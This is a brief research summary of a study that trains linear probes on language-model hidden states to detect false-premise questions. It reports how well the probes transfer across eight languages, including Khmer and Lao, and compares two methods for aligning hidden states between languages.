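Xiao and colleagues trained probes on the last question token to predict whether a question has a false premise, then tested how well the probes transferred between eight languages. Transfer worked best in the middle layers for Llama and in somewhat later layers for Qwen. Even at Qwen2.5-7B's best layer, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer transferred better to other languages than probes trained on those languages did to Khmer.

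They reduced these losses without retraining the probe. One method shifts the target language's hidden states so that their mean matches the source language's. Like any re-centering, this leaves a linear probe's ranking unchanged. The other uses translated questions to fit a matrix that maps each target-language state to the source-language state for the same question. This can change the ranking, and it closed most of the gap.

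The second method applies to languages and has no obvious equivalent for subjects, because a medical question can't be translated into a legal one. A refusal probe may also need a new threshold for each language, because the model may decline false-premise questions less often in Lao than in English.
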